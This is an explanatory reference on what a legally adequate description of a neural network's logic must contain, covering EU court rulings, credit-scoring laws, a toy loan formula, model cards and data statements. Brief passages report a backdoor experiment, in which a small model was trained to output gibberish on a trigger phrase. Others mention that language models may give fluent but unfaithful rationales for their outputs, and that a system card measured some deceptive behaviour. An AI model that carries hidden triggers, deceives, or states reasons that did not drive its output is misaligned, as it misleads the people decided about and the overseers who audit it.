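# What a legally adequate description of a neural network's logic could contain

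## What it means to ask for a neural network's logic

Banks, employers and public offices use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for an official to sign. Several laws entitle those people to an explanation of how the decision was made. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU AI Act grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) compares the two wordings and notes how much legal experts disagree about what they require. If the program is a checklist that somebody wrote, the explanation can be a copy of the checklist. A neural network is harder to explain because nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

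### A network small enough to read

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations that multiplies and adds input numbers to produce output numbers. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters. Engineers generally don't choose them by hand. The weights start out random, and a separate program runs the network on many examples, adjusting the weights each time to make the right answer slightly more likely. Engineers call this process training, although Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares their role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

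The smallest network has a single unit. Suppose a lender uses this one to score loan applicants:

Score = 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.3 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

A score of 1.5 or more means approval. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand euros, one missed payment and two years at the address scores 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone who can multiply can work out what would have changed this network's decision. The applicant fell 0.4 short. An income of 40 would have closed the gap exactly. A clean payment record alone would not have, since 1.4 is still a refusal. Any letter the applicant sent with the form made no difference, because the formula does not include letters.

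The lender is invented, but real scores can come close to this. The German credit agency SCHUFA now scores people from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria, and tells them they can work out their score from their own data. SCHUFA says it had to simplify its scoring to make that possible.

### The same decision from a language model

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The model receives the same three figures, an instruction to rate the application from 0 to 100, and a letter in which the applicant explains that they missed the payment in a month they spent in hospital.

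This is plausible. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) used such an instruction for a $10,000 consumer loan to see how ratings changed with the applicant's race, sex and education. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviewed 60 papers on language models in credit assessment. A later system, *LendNova* (2026), predicts default directly from text and came within 3.63% of the industry's baseline on a standard measure of how well a score separates those who default from those who repay.

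A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of units and produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In its basic training, it predicts the next word in a vast collection of text, trillions of times. It produces the loan applicant's rating the same way it produces any other next word.

The biggest change is in the number of weights. The formula has three, while Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, arranged in 93 layers, according to the company's summary, *Kimi K3*. Anyone may download all of these weights. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a model of 200 billion weights, printed in ordinary type, would cover about 46 square miles. At that rate, Kimi K3 would cover about 640 square miles.

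Those sheets would be complete in one sense, because a lender with the weights, the program that runs them and enough hardware can recompute any output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree that this is a complete description but deny that it lets anyone understand how the network works. They explain this in terms of compression. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any set of rules a player collects still leaves out a lot about how to play better. A network that copes with a complicated world has presumably absorbed much of that complexity, in which case a short summary will describe it poorly. Lillicrap and Kording offer this as a conjecture, and they leave open that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks.

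They also had human readers in mind. In November 2026 several groups tested whether AI models read weights any better than people do, after researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from the raw numbers what a small network was for. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed the basic result. Astra always named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. They then trained networks on three new games. Astra worked out where things were on the board, such as the nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole, but not which action hits the mole. In a harder test, they trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Given the weights of this model and a clean one, Astra identified the sabotaged model in all ten runs but never found the trigger.

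Yet two AI agents turned a different game network back into ordinary program code that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra had written that network's weights itself, following a plan. So the difficulty with a trained network seems to come from how its weights were set, and cannot be merely that it consists of numbers. A larger benchmark also suggests this. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), Astra could write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times, and 241 of its 243 failures were on networks that had learned their weights from data.

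The size of the network also matters. Liu and Yang, cited in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), found that Astra without tools was reliable on networks of 353 weights but did worse on networks of 3,457. A confident answer can also be wrong. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of the weights, about 125,000, of an image classifier. The network sorted satellite pictures almost perfectly, but Claude mistook it for one that recognizes animals. All these networks are thousands of times smaller than a model like Kimi K3.

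In the new model, no weight belongs to missed payments. The same weights process the payment record, the letter and everything else typed in, so the lender has no −0.3 to point to when explaining the refusal to the applicant. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether mentioning the hospital stay reduced the effect of the missed payment or hurt the application further by revealing an illness, or whether the spelling or surname counted. There is also no longer a simple answer to how much income would have been enough, because the amount may depend on what the letter contains.

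The remaining option is to experiment. The lender can delete the letter, or change the income from 30 to 40, and run the model again to see whether the rating changes. Researchers with access to the model's internals can record its activations, the outputs of its internal components, and alter them one at a time. These tests produce evidence, but it is not always straightforward. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could change the model's apparent knowledge by altering a different place.

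The lender could also ask the model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked for a repayment probability and a brief explanation in the same answer. But the model generates the explanation word by word, as it does the number, and the explanation may not be faithful to what the model computed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points to the danger that, in credit decisions, a fluent but ungrounded rationale can persuade people more than the correct one.

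### What "logic" can refer to

The legal phrase does not specify which of these the applicant should get. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, lists what the "logic" of a credit score might cover under EU consumer credit law, from the bare fact that an AI system was involved to a set of formulas tracing every step from input to output.

Most candidate descriptions use "logic" in one of four senses. It can mean the code and weights themselves, or the general procedure, which covers what information the system uses and which way each item tends to push the result. It can also mean the causes of one output, such as what in an application led to its refusal, or the reasons that would justify the refusal if somebody challenged it.

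With the one-unit network, a single line of arithmetic supplies everything but the justification. A lender using the language model, however, can have every weight and still be unable to state the general procedure, or know roughly how the model generally treats missed payments and still not know what led it to reject this applicant.

Even the formula does not justify a decision. The weight of 0.1 shows that a recent move lowers the applicant's score, but not that a lender ought to hold a recent move against anyone. IAPP's *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR* gives a starker example: the true explanation of a decision may be that the person belongs to an ethnic minority, and the person would then object to the explanation itself. SCHUFA's simplified score has drawn a milder objection. In a complaint reproduced by the German consumer federation vzbv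 (2026), a consumer whose rating had slipped to "good", with no change in their finances that they could identify, called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

Górski concludes that justification is what a consumer needs. He argues that people expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not a record of firing neurons. His argument is persuasive about what a reader can use but less persuasive about trust, because a lender could write an impeccable justification around a reason that had no influence on the rating. As *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* observes, a supervisor has an interest in knowing whether the stated reason is the operative one, and can establish that only by examining what caused the output.

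Under any of these meanings, an account of a model's logic can be a system description, which covers how the model works in general, or a decision explanation, which covers why it produced a particular output for one person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, also separate the two by timing. Before any decision, a lender can describe only the system: the types of data, the purpose of the score, and the likely consequences. Afterwards, it can also explain the individual case.

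A second applicant to the same lender has an income of 50, five missed payments and one year at the address. The formula gives 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the lender refuses this applicant too. Both applicants would receive the same system description, but their decision explanations would differ, because a clean payment record would have won the second applicant the loan and would not have helped the first. Wachter and colleagues note an exception for simple linear models. If the lender publishes the whole formula, the system description contains every decision explanation, and each applicant can work out their own in advance, which they could not do with the language model.

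According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the GDPR's duty to inform people when their data are collected concerns the system's general logic, while the AI Act's right to an explanation concerns the decision taken. Whether the GDPR also entitles people to an explanation of a decision made about them was disputed for years, until the EU Court of Justice addressed the question in 2025.

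### Who asks, and what for

The person a decision is about tends to have practical questions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give two: "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. A refused applicant needs an explanation that is short, in ordinary language, and specific enough to dispute.

A court hearing the applicant's case has to decide whether the lender's account is true and sufficient, so it needs material that an expert can check. A regulator is usually more concerned with patterns across thousands of refusals that no single applicant could notice, such as a model marking down letters written in imperfect German. A system description backed by test results may be more useful for finding these patterns than any number of letters explaining individual refusals.

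A company may also build on somebody else's model. If the lender downloaded Kimi K3, it knows little about how Moonshot trained it. The lender must still provide the explanation under the GDPR because it is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the applicant's data. Under the AI Act, the lender is the deployer, which uses the system, and Moonshot is the model's provider, which developed it. Górski warns that when several firms share the work, poor communication or trade secrecy may keep each from knowing what happens outside its own part. He also doubts that any one explanation can serve all these readers.

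### Four candidates for the content

Two of the candidates, model cards and data statements, are system descriptions. A model card is a structured document that describes a model's intended uses, training and test results. Moonshot's summary of Kimi K3 is an example. A data statement records where the text in a language dataset came from and whose language it represents.

A counterfactual explanation applies to a single decision and states a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For instance, the first applicant would have got the loan with an income of 40. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations* (2017) proposed it as a way to explain decisions without describing the model's internal workings.

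Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal parts and steps by which a network produces its outputs. Their findings could in principle be used in either a system description or a decision explanation.

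## What statutes and court judgments require

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A controller may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the controller relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires the controller to answer concisely and in plain language.

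None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but courts do not treat recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, as creating rights on their own. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman circulated a paper saying that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that no such right existed. They pointed out that Article 22 lists the safeguards a person can claim, and an explanation is not on the list. The phrase about logic also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which list what controllers must disclose when they obtain someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. If the words mean the same thing in Article 15, a person can claim only a description of the system.

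Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in 2017. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision, and that a right to such information is a right to explanation, whatever the legal text calls it.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to those based "solely" on automated processing, so many decisions would fall outside a right to an explanation even if it existed. It describes the modernized Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection, as more generously worded.

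The question eventually reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), where an Advocate General gives an independent opinion before the judges rule. By then the literature was large enough that Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) cited nine publications in one footnote of his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### When a score counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor assessment from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and broadly how its scoring worked but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which data it had used or how much each item counted. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

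If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have explained the score.

The Court closed this gap by ruling, in Richard de la Tour's summary, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor SCHUFA scores.

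The test is therefore how much the score influences the outcome, regardless of who formally issues the decision. The Court did not say how much influence is enough. If a lender weighs the score alongside several other factors, Article 22 may still not apply, and the applicant would then have to rely on another law.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what an explanation must contain. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or renew a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer referred to as CK. The operator had relied on a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), whose automated assessment was that CK could not afford the payments.

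CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding anything to what it had already told her. It had only sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

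That ruling was final, but D&B supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed a more serious problem. The information D&B had sent CK described her credit standing as very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The calculation described as "equal weighting" therefore did not seem to be the one that had led to the refusal.

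The Vienna court now had to spell out what D&B must hand over, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data D&B had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

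So that CK could check these items, the expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert's report called for at least 25 comparable, non-anonymized profiles.

With the formula and her own values, CK could have recalculated her score, as an applicant can with the one-unit loan network described earlier. The comparison cases would have let her test whether D&B used that formula. But they would also have exposed other people's financial data, and D&B claimed its algorithm was a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of the list the GDPR required. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided *OQ v Land Hessen*. It ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won in Austria.

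### What the Court required

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the GDPR. For the English "meaningful", the Dutch text uses a word that means "useful" and the Romanian text one that means "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish words convey importance. The German word can refer to how intelligible or how valuable the information is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It found "logic" just as broad, since the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles".

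The Court concluded from these words and the rule's purpose that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a specific result.

The Court also held, adopting Richard de la Tour's wording, that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of its result. A controller must therefore explain the decision as well as describe the system. Wachter and colleagues had been correct that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, but the Court located the right in Article 15. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

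The judgment contains no numbered test. Its central passage, paragraphs 55 to 66, can be reduced to four conditions, and this summary is the present reference's own. An explanation must be:

1. true to the procedure applied
2. clear about the personal data used
3. short and intelligible
4. sufficient to contest the decision

A clear description is not enough if the company did not use the procedure it describes. This follows from the words "actually applied", which the Court used three times in that passage, and from what the judges said about CK's contradictory information. If the Vienna court confirms that the real profiling differed from what D&B told her, D&B must explain how it arrived at the real result and account for the difference.

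CK must be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used in the decision. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which demands more than a list of data fields. The press release is not binding, but it is hard to see how D&B could explain its procedure without saying what it did with the data. Richard de la Tour had also asked for the weighting of each criterion, but the judges did not repeat that. They also separated this condition from the accuracy of the data, which a person can check by using the general right to a copy of their data.

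Article 12 requires information to be concise and in plain language. On this point, the Court approved guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

The other conditions serve the last one. According to the Court, people are given this information mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) cites a description of contestability as the "backbone" of Article 22. It interprets the right to an explanation as covering any evidence that helps people understand how a decision came about, whether or not that evidence comes from a technical explanation tool. CK, for example, would have needed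 to know that her address counted before she could argue that D&B had the wrong one, or that an address is a poor guide to whether someone pays a phone bill.

The Court's formula covers two of the four senses of "logic" in section 1: the general procedure and the causes of one output. Code and weights alone do not satisfy it. The judgment requires D&B to tell CK enough to dispute the decision, but not to justify its scoring. The argument about whether the decision was right comes afterwards.

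### Why a true account can still fail

The CJEU ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, sent on its own nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation. Both could be accurate, but most people could not follow the formula, and the description would be too long to be useful.

Neither objection is very strong for the one-unit loan network, whose whole formula fits on one line. For a language model such as Kimi K3, a list of steps would contain billions of multiplications for each word of output.

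A lender that uses such a model has to leave nearly all of the computation out of its explanation. The Court requires the explanation to cover all "relevant" information, and the purpose of letting people contest the decision helps determine what is relevant. The judgment does not say how far a summary can depart from the computation before it no longer describes the procedure "actually applied".

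This difficulty arises even with the small formula. Suppose the lender tells the first applicant that income and a missed payment led to the refusal. This short summary covers the two largest numbers in the calculation. But the applicant was 0.4 short of the pass mark, and each year at the same address adds 0.1, so four more years there would have secured the loan with no change in income or payment record. Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits something the applicant could have used, for example if the lender has an old address on file. Anyone with the formula can spot this omission, but a lender using a language model may not know what its own summary leaves out.

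The Court did suggest that the Vienna court could find a short answer sufficient, such as telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A later section covers that method.

The complexity of the operations does not relieve a controller of its duty to explain, as the 2018 guidelines stated and the Court confirmed. A bank therefore cannot deny a refused applicant an explanation on the grounds that nobody understands neural networks. If it cannot produce an explanation that meets the conditions, its safest course is to use a model it can explain.

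The judges were considering a system with a formula, a set of factors and a value for each factor. The phrase "procedure and principles" naturally describes a scoring rule that somebody designed. It fits a trained network less well, because researchers would first have to discover the network's principles, and these may not exist in a form short enough to state. The judgment contains no exception or guidance for this case.

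### Who checks that the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for CK to check its accuracy. It feared that otherwise any controller could send false information, which would make the right worthless.

Richard de la Tour wrote in his opinion that people must be able to verify that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria on one side and the result on the other. This demanding standard comes close to what experiments on a model are meant to establish. He also thought that controllers need not disclose algorithms that a person without technical training could not understand. He suggested showing people anonymized examples of similar cases to help them understand a decision. He accepted that people may sometimes receive too little information to verify anything.

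The judges answered the question together with two others, and their answer does not include the phrase about a verifiable causal link. The judgment therefore entitles CK to a true explanation but does not clearly entitle her to the means of checking it, which is probably the judgment's weakest point. In her case, the falsehood came to light only because the information she received contradicted the refusal. A plausible falsehood that agreed with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

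An authority or a court can look further, including when a controller claims trade secrecy. According to the CJEU, a controller that considers the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

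The Vienna court itself pointed out that, under this procedure, CK may still be unable to check the explanation or argue against it if only the judge sees the details. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon because, in his view, companies did not have to give the person the algorithm anyway.

A judge who receives a neural network's trillions of weights in confidence understands the model no better than the applicant does. The court would need an expert to test the model and report whether the results match the company's account. Scientific evidence about a network's internal workings is more likely to enter a case through such an expert than through a letter to a refused customer.

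The fines that German authorities have imposed so far were for explaining too little. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit record. When the customer asked why, the bank sent only general remarks about its scoring. In 2025, after the CJEU's ruling, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros because it did not properly explain, when asked, why its system had rejected credit card applicants with good credit. Neither authority had to decide how closely a detailed explanation must match the model.

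### Similar duties in other laws

Other laws ask for overlapping but different things. The table gives their requirements in paraphrase.

| Law | Who must explain, and when | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, for a solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result |
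| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, if it bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | The lender, if it uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
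| French administrative code, Article R.311-3-1-2 | A public body, on request, for an individual decision based on an algorithm | How and how far the algorithm contributed; the data and their sources; the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, applied to the person's situation; the operations performed |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, after refusing credit | The specific principal reasons |
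| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A business, if the technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The purpose, the logic by which the technology processed the consumer's data, and the outcome |

Article 86 covers decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must affect people in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The article does not use the word "logic". A lender could arguably comply by saying that the model produced a rating and that an official gave it great weight but also looked at the missed payment. Whether the "main elements of the decision" include what happened inside the model is open to argument. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, who may know less about the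 model than the provider that built it. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use, but providers keep the technical documentation for the authorities. The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The Consumer Credit Directive is broader than the GDPR in that it covers any creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a person approve the result. Consumers can give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because its wording resembles the GDPR's, Górski considers the GDPR an important guide to what the lender must explain, although he notes that not everybody agrees. If he is right, the four conditions will also apply to many decisions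 that people make with the help of a model. He also objects that the GDPR's provisions concentrate on the algorithm and disregard the social setting of the decision.

The French code comes closest to what the Vienna court's expert wanted. It requires a public body to give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, and to apply them to the person's own situation. This is easy with a points system for allocating school places, but a language model may have no parameter for anything a citizen would recognize.

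France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, held in decision 2018-765 DC that a public body must understand and control its algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person concerned. The body therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. Nor may it rely solely on an algorithm whose operating principles it cannot disclose without breaching a protected secret, whereas the CJEU has a judge balance the competing interests when an algorithm is secret.

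Most neural networks in use have weights that stay fixed after training until an engineer updates them. They do not revise their own rules between cases, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply to them. The general requirement to be able to explain in detail is the greater obstacle, and it applies equally to networks that never change.

American law requires a much shorter explanation. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must disclose every principal reason, using only factors it actually considered, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. The commentary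 suggests that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary describes ways to select the principal reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that in the one-unit loan network these people received on average 1.44 points for income, −0.15 for missed payments and 0.3 for years at the address. The first applicant received 1.2, −0.3 and 0.2. The shortfalls are 0.24, 0.15 and 0.1, so the lender would name income first and then missed payments.

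This works because each factor has its own points. A lender using a language model would first need to divide the rating among the inputs. Feature attribution methods attempt this, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones depends on how reliable those methods are. Even with reliable reasons, the American notice would probably not satisfy the CJEU, because two or three phrases hardly describe a procedure.

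The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a circular in 2022 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give specific reasons as other lenders. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty itself does not depend on the circular, because Congress put it in the statute.

California's rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are closer to the European approach. They apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The information about logic must let consumers understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them, and it may include the parameters behind that output. A business may choose to leave out trade secrets, whereas in the EU an authority or a court makes that decision.

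### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include those used to assess creditworthiness.

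Formally, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, and the amending law changes nothing between Articles 77 and 95. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the article on dates, lists neither Article 86 nor its chapter among the exceptions.

The Article 86 right to an explanation may give people little in practice for now. It applies to decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

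The deployer has a stronger argument in the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only once the design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the provision refers to the whole regulation. Read literally, it means a lender who installed a scoring model in the autumn of 2026 would owe nobody an Article 86 explanation until it significantly changed the model's design, which might never happen. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital on this grace period mainly discusses sales and certification, so an applicant could argue that legislators never meant it to remove a personal right, but the literal reading is more natural. For now, someone refused a loan by a fully automated system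 has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed amendments to the GDPR that would leave the wording of Article 15(1)(h) unchanged. They would rewrite the beginning of Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are lawful, and would specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then automate more decisions with confidence, and would have to explain them.

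Another proposed change would let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use this to refuse a customer who mainly wants to win a contract dispute. It would have to reconcile that refusal with the 2025 judgment, in which the CJEU held that the main purpose of the information is to enable people to contest the decision.

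## What published model and data documentation contains

A lender that has to explain why it refused a loan can start with existing documents. The company that built the model has usually published some information about it, and the EU AI Act requires the company to document more.

### Model cards

In 2018 most companies released trained models with little indication of how well they worked or for whom. Joy Buolamwini discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made many more errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages, with nine sections, so that buyers could learn of such failures before using a model.

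| Section of the card | What the developer records | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license, contact address | Readers confuse versions or overlook a conflict of interest |
| Intended use | Purposes and users in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Someone uses the model for a job it does not suit |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Developers never ask where performance might vary |
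| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds and reasons for choosing them | One flattering number hides the errors that hurt people |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, or the tests cover only easy cases |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Users cannot anticipate biases the model may have absorbed |
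| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | A good average conceals a group that the model fails |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Developers release a model without considering who could suffer |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed | Readers take a missing result for a good one |

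One sample model card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second card covers a program that rates how toxic a comment is, and warns against using it to make judgments about specific individuals. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card is valid for only one version.

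Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model would use its model card to understand it better or to seek a remedy. But they mention explanation tools, such as images that highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, only as optional additions. They acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

### Data statements and datasheets

A language model can also fail when developers train it on one population's language and then use it on another's. Bender and Friedman (2018) raise this concern about language technology in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*.

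A data statement begins with the curation rationale, which records what the collectors included and why, so that later users can judge what other texts a system trained on the data might handle. The language variety field names the dialect as well as the language, because a system that works on one kind of German may fail on another. The speaker demographic field lists the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social background of the people whose words the collectors used. These all affect how people write, so the system is likely to work less well for groups missing from the data. The annotator demographic field describes the people who labeled the texts, whose backgrounds influence, for instance, what they consider rude or polite.

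Two more fields record the speech situation (when, where and for whom people produced the language) and the text characteristics (its genre and topic). Users can then see that a system trained on newspaper articles may not handle private letters well. Collectors can also note recording quality and other relevant details. A provenance appendix preserves the statements of older datasets, which might otherwise be lost when someone merges collections.

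Suppose the refused loan applicant from section 1 wrote the letter about the hospital stay in a second language. An expert could learn from a data statement whether the model was trained on text by many such writers, but not whether it misread this letter. For a model like Kimi K3, even the makeup of the training data may have no good description, because nobody can list the age and native language of everyone whose writing is in a vast collection of web text.

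In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues also proposed datasheets, which apply the same approach to datasets of any kind. The name comes from the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they created it, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who will maintain it.

### A system card from September 2026

AI companies now also publish system cards, which are much longer and cover both a model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The card's opening explains that the two names refer to one underlying model in two configurations.

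Anthropic then reports that the model advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. This summarizes test results, which outsiders with access to the model and the tests could check. Anthropic next says that Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This describes what the safeguards are designed to do, and only testing can show how often they succeed. None of these opening statements describes how the model gets from an input to an output. The statement about safeguards comes closest, but it covers which requests the model will answer, not how it produces its answers.

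Safeguards can change which model answers a query. Anthropic explains on the product page for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that many queries its safeguards flag go automatically to less capable models. A loan application is unlikely to trigger a biology filter, but a lender would still need a record of which model produced a rating before relying on a system card to describe that model.

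Documentation also mixes measurements with conclusions. When Anthropic announced the earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, in Mythos 5. It inferred that Fable 5's level "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Fable 5's extra safeguards do not affect such behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a broader judgment, that Fable 5 poses "very low alignment risk", which no single test could establish.

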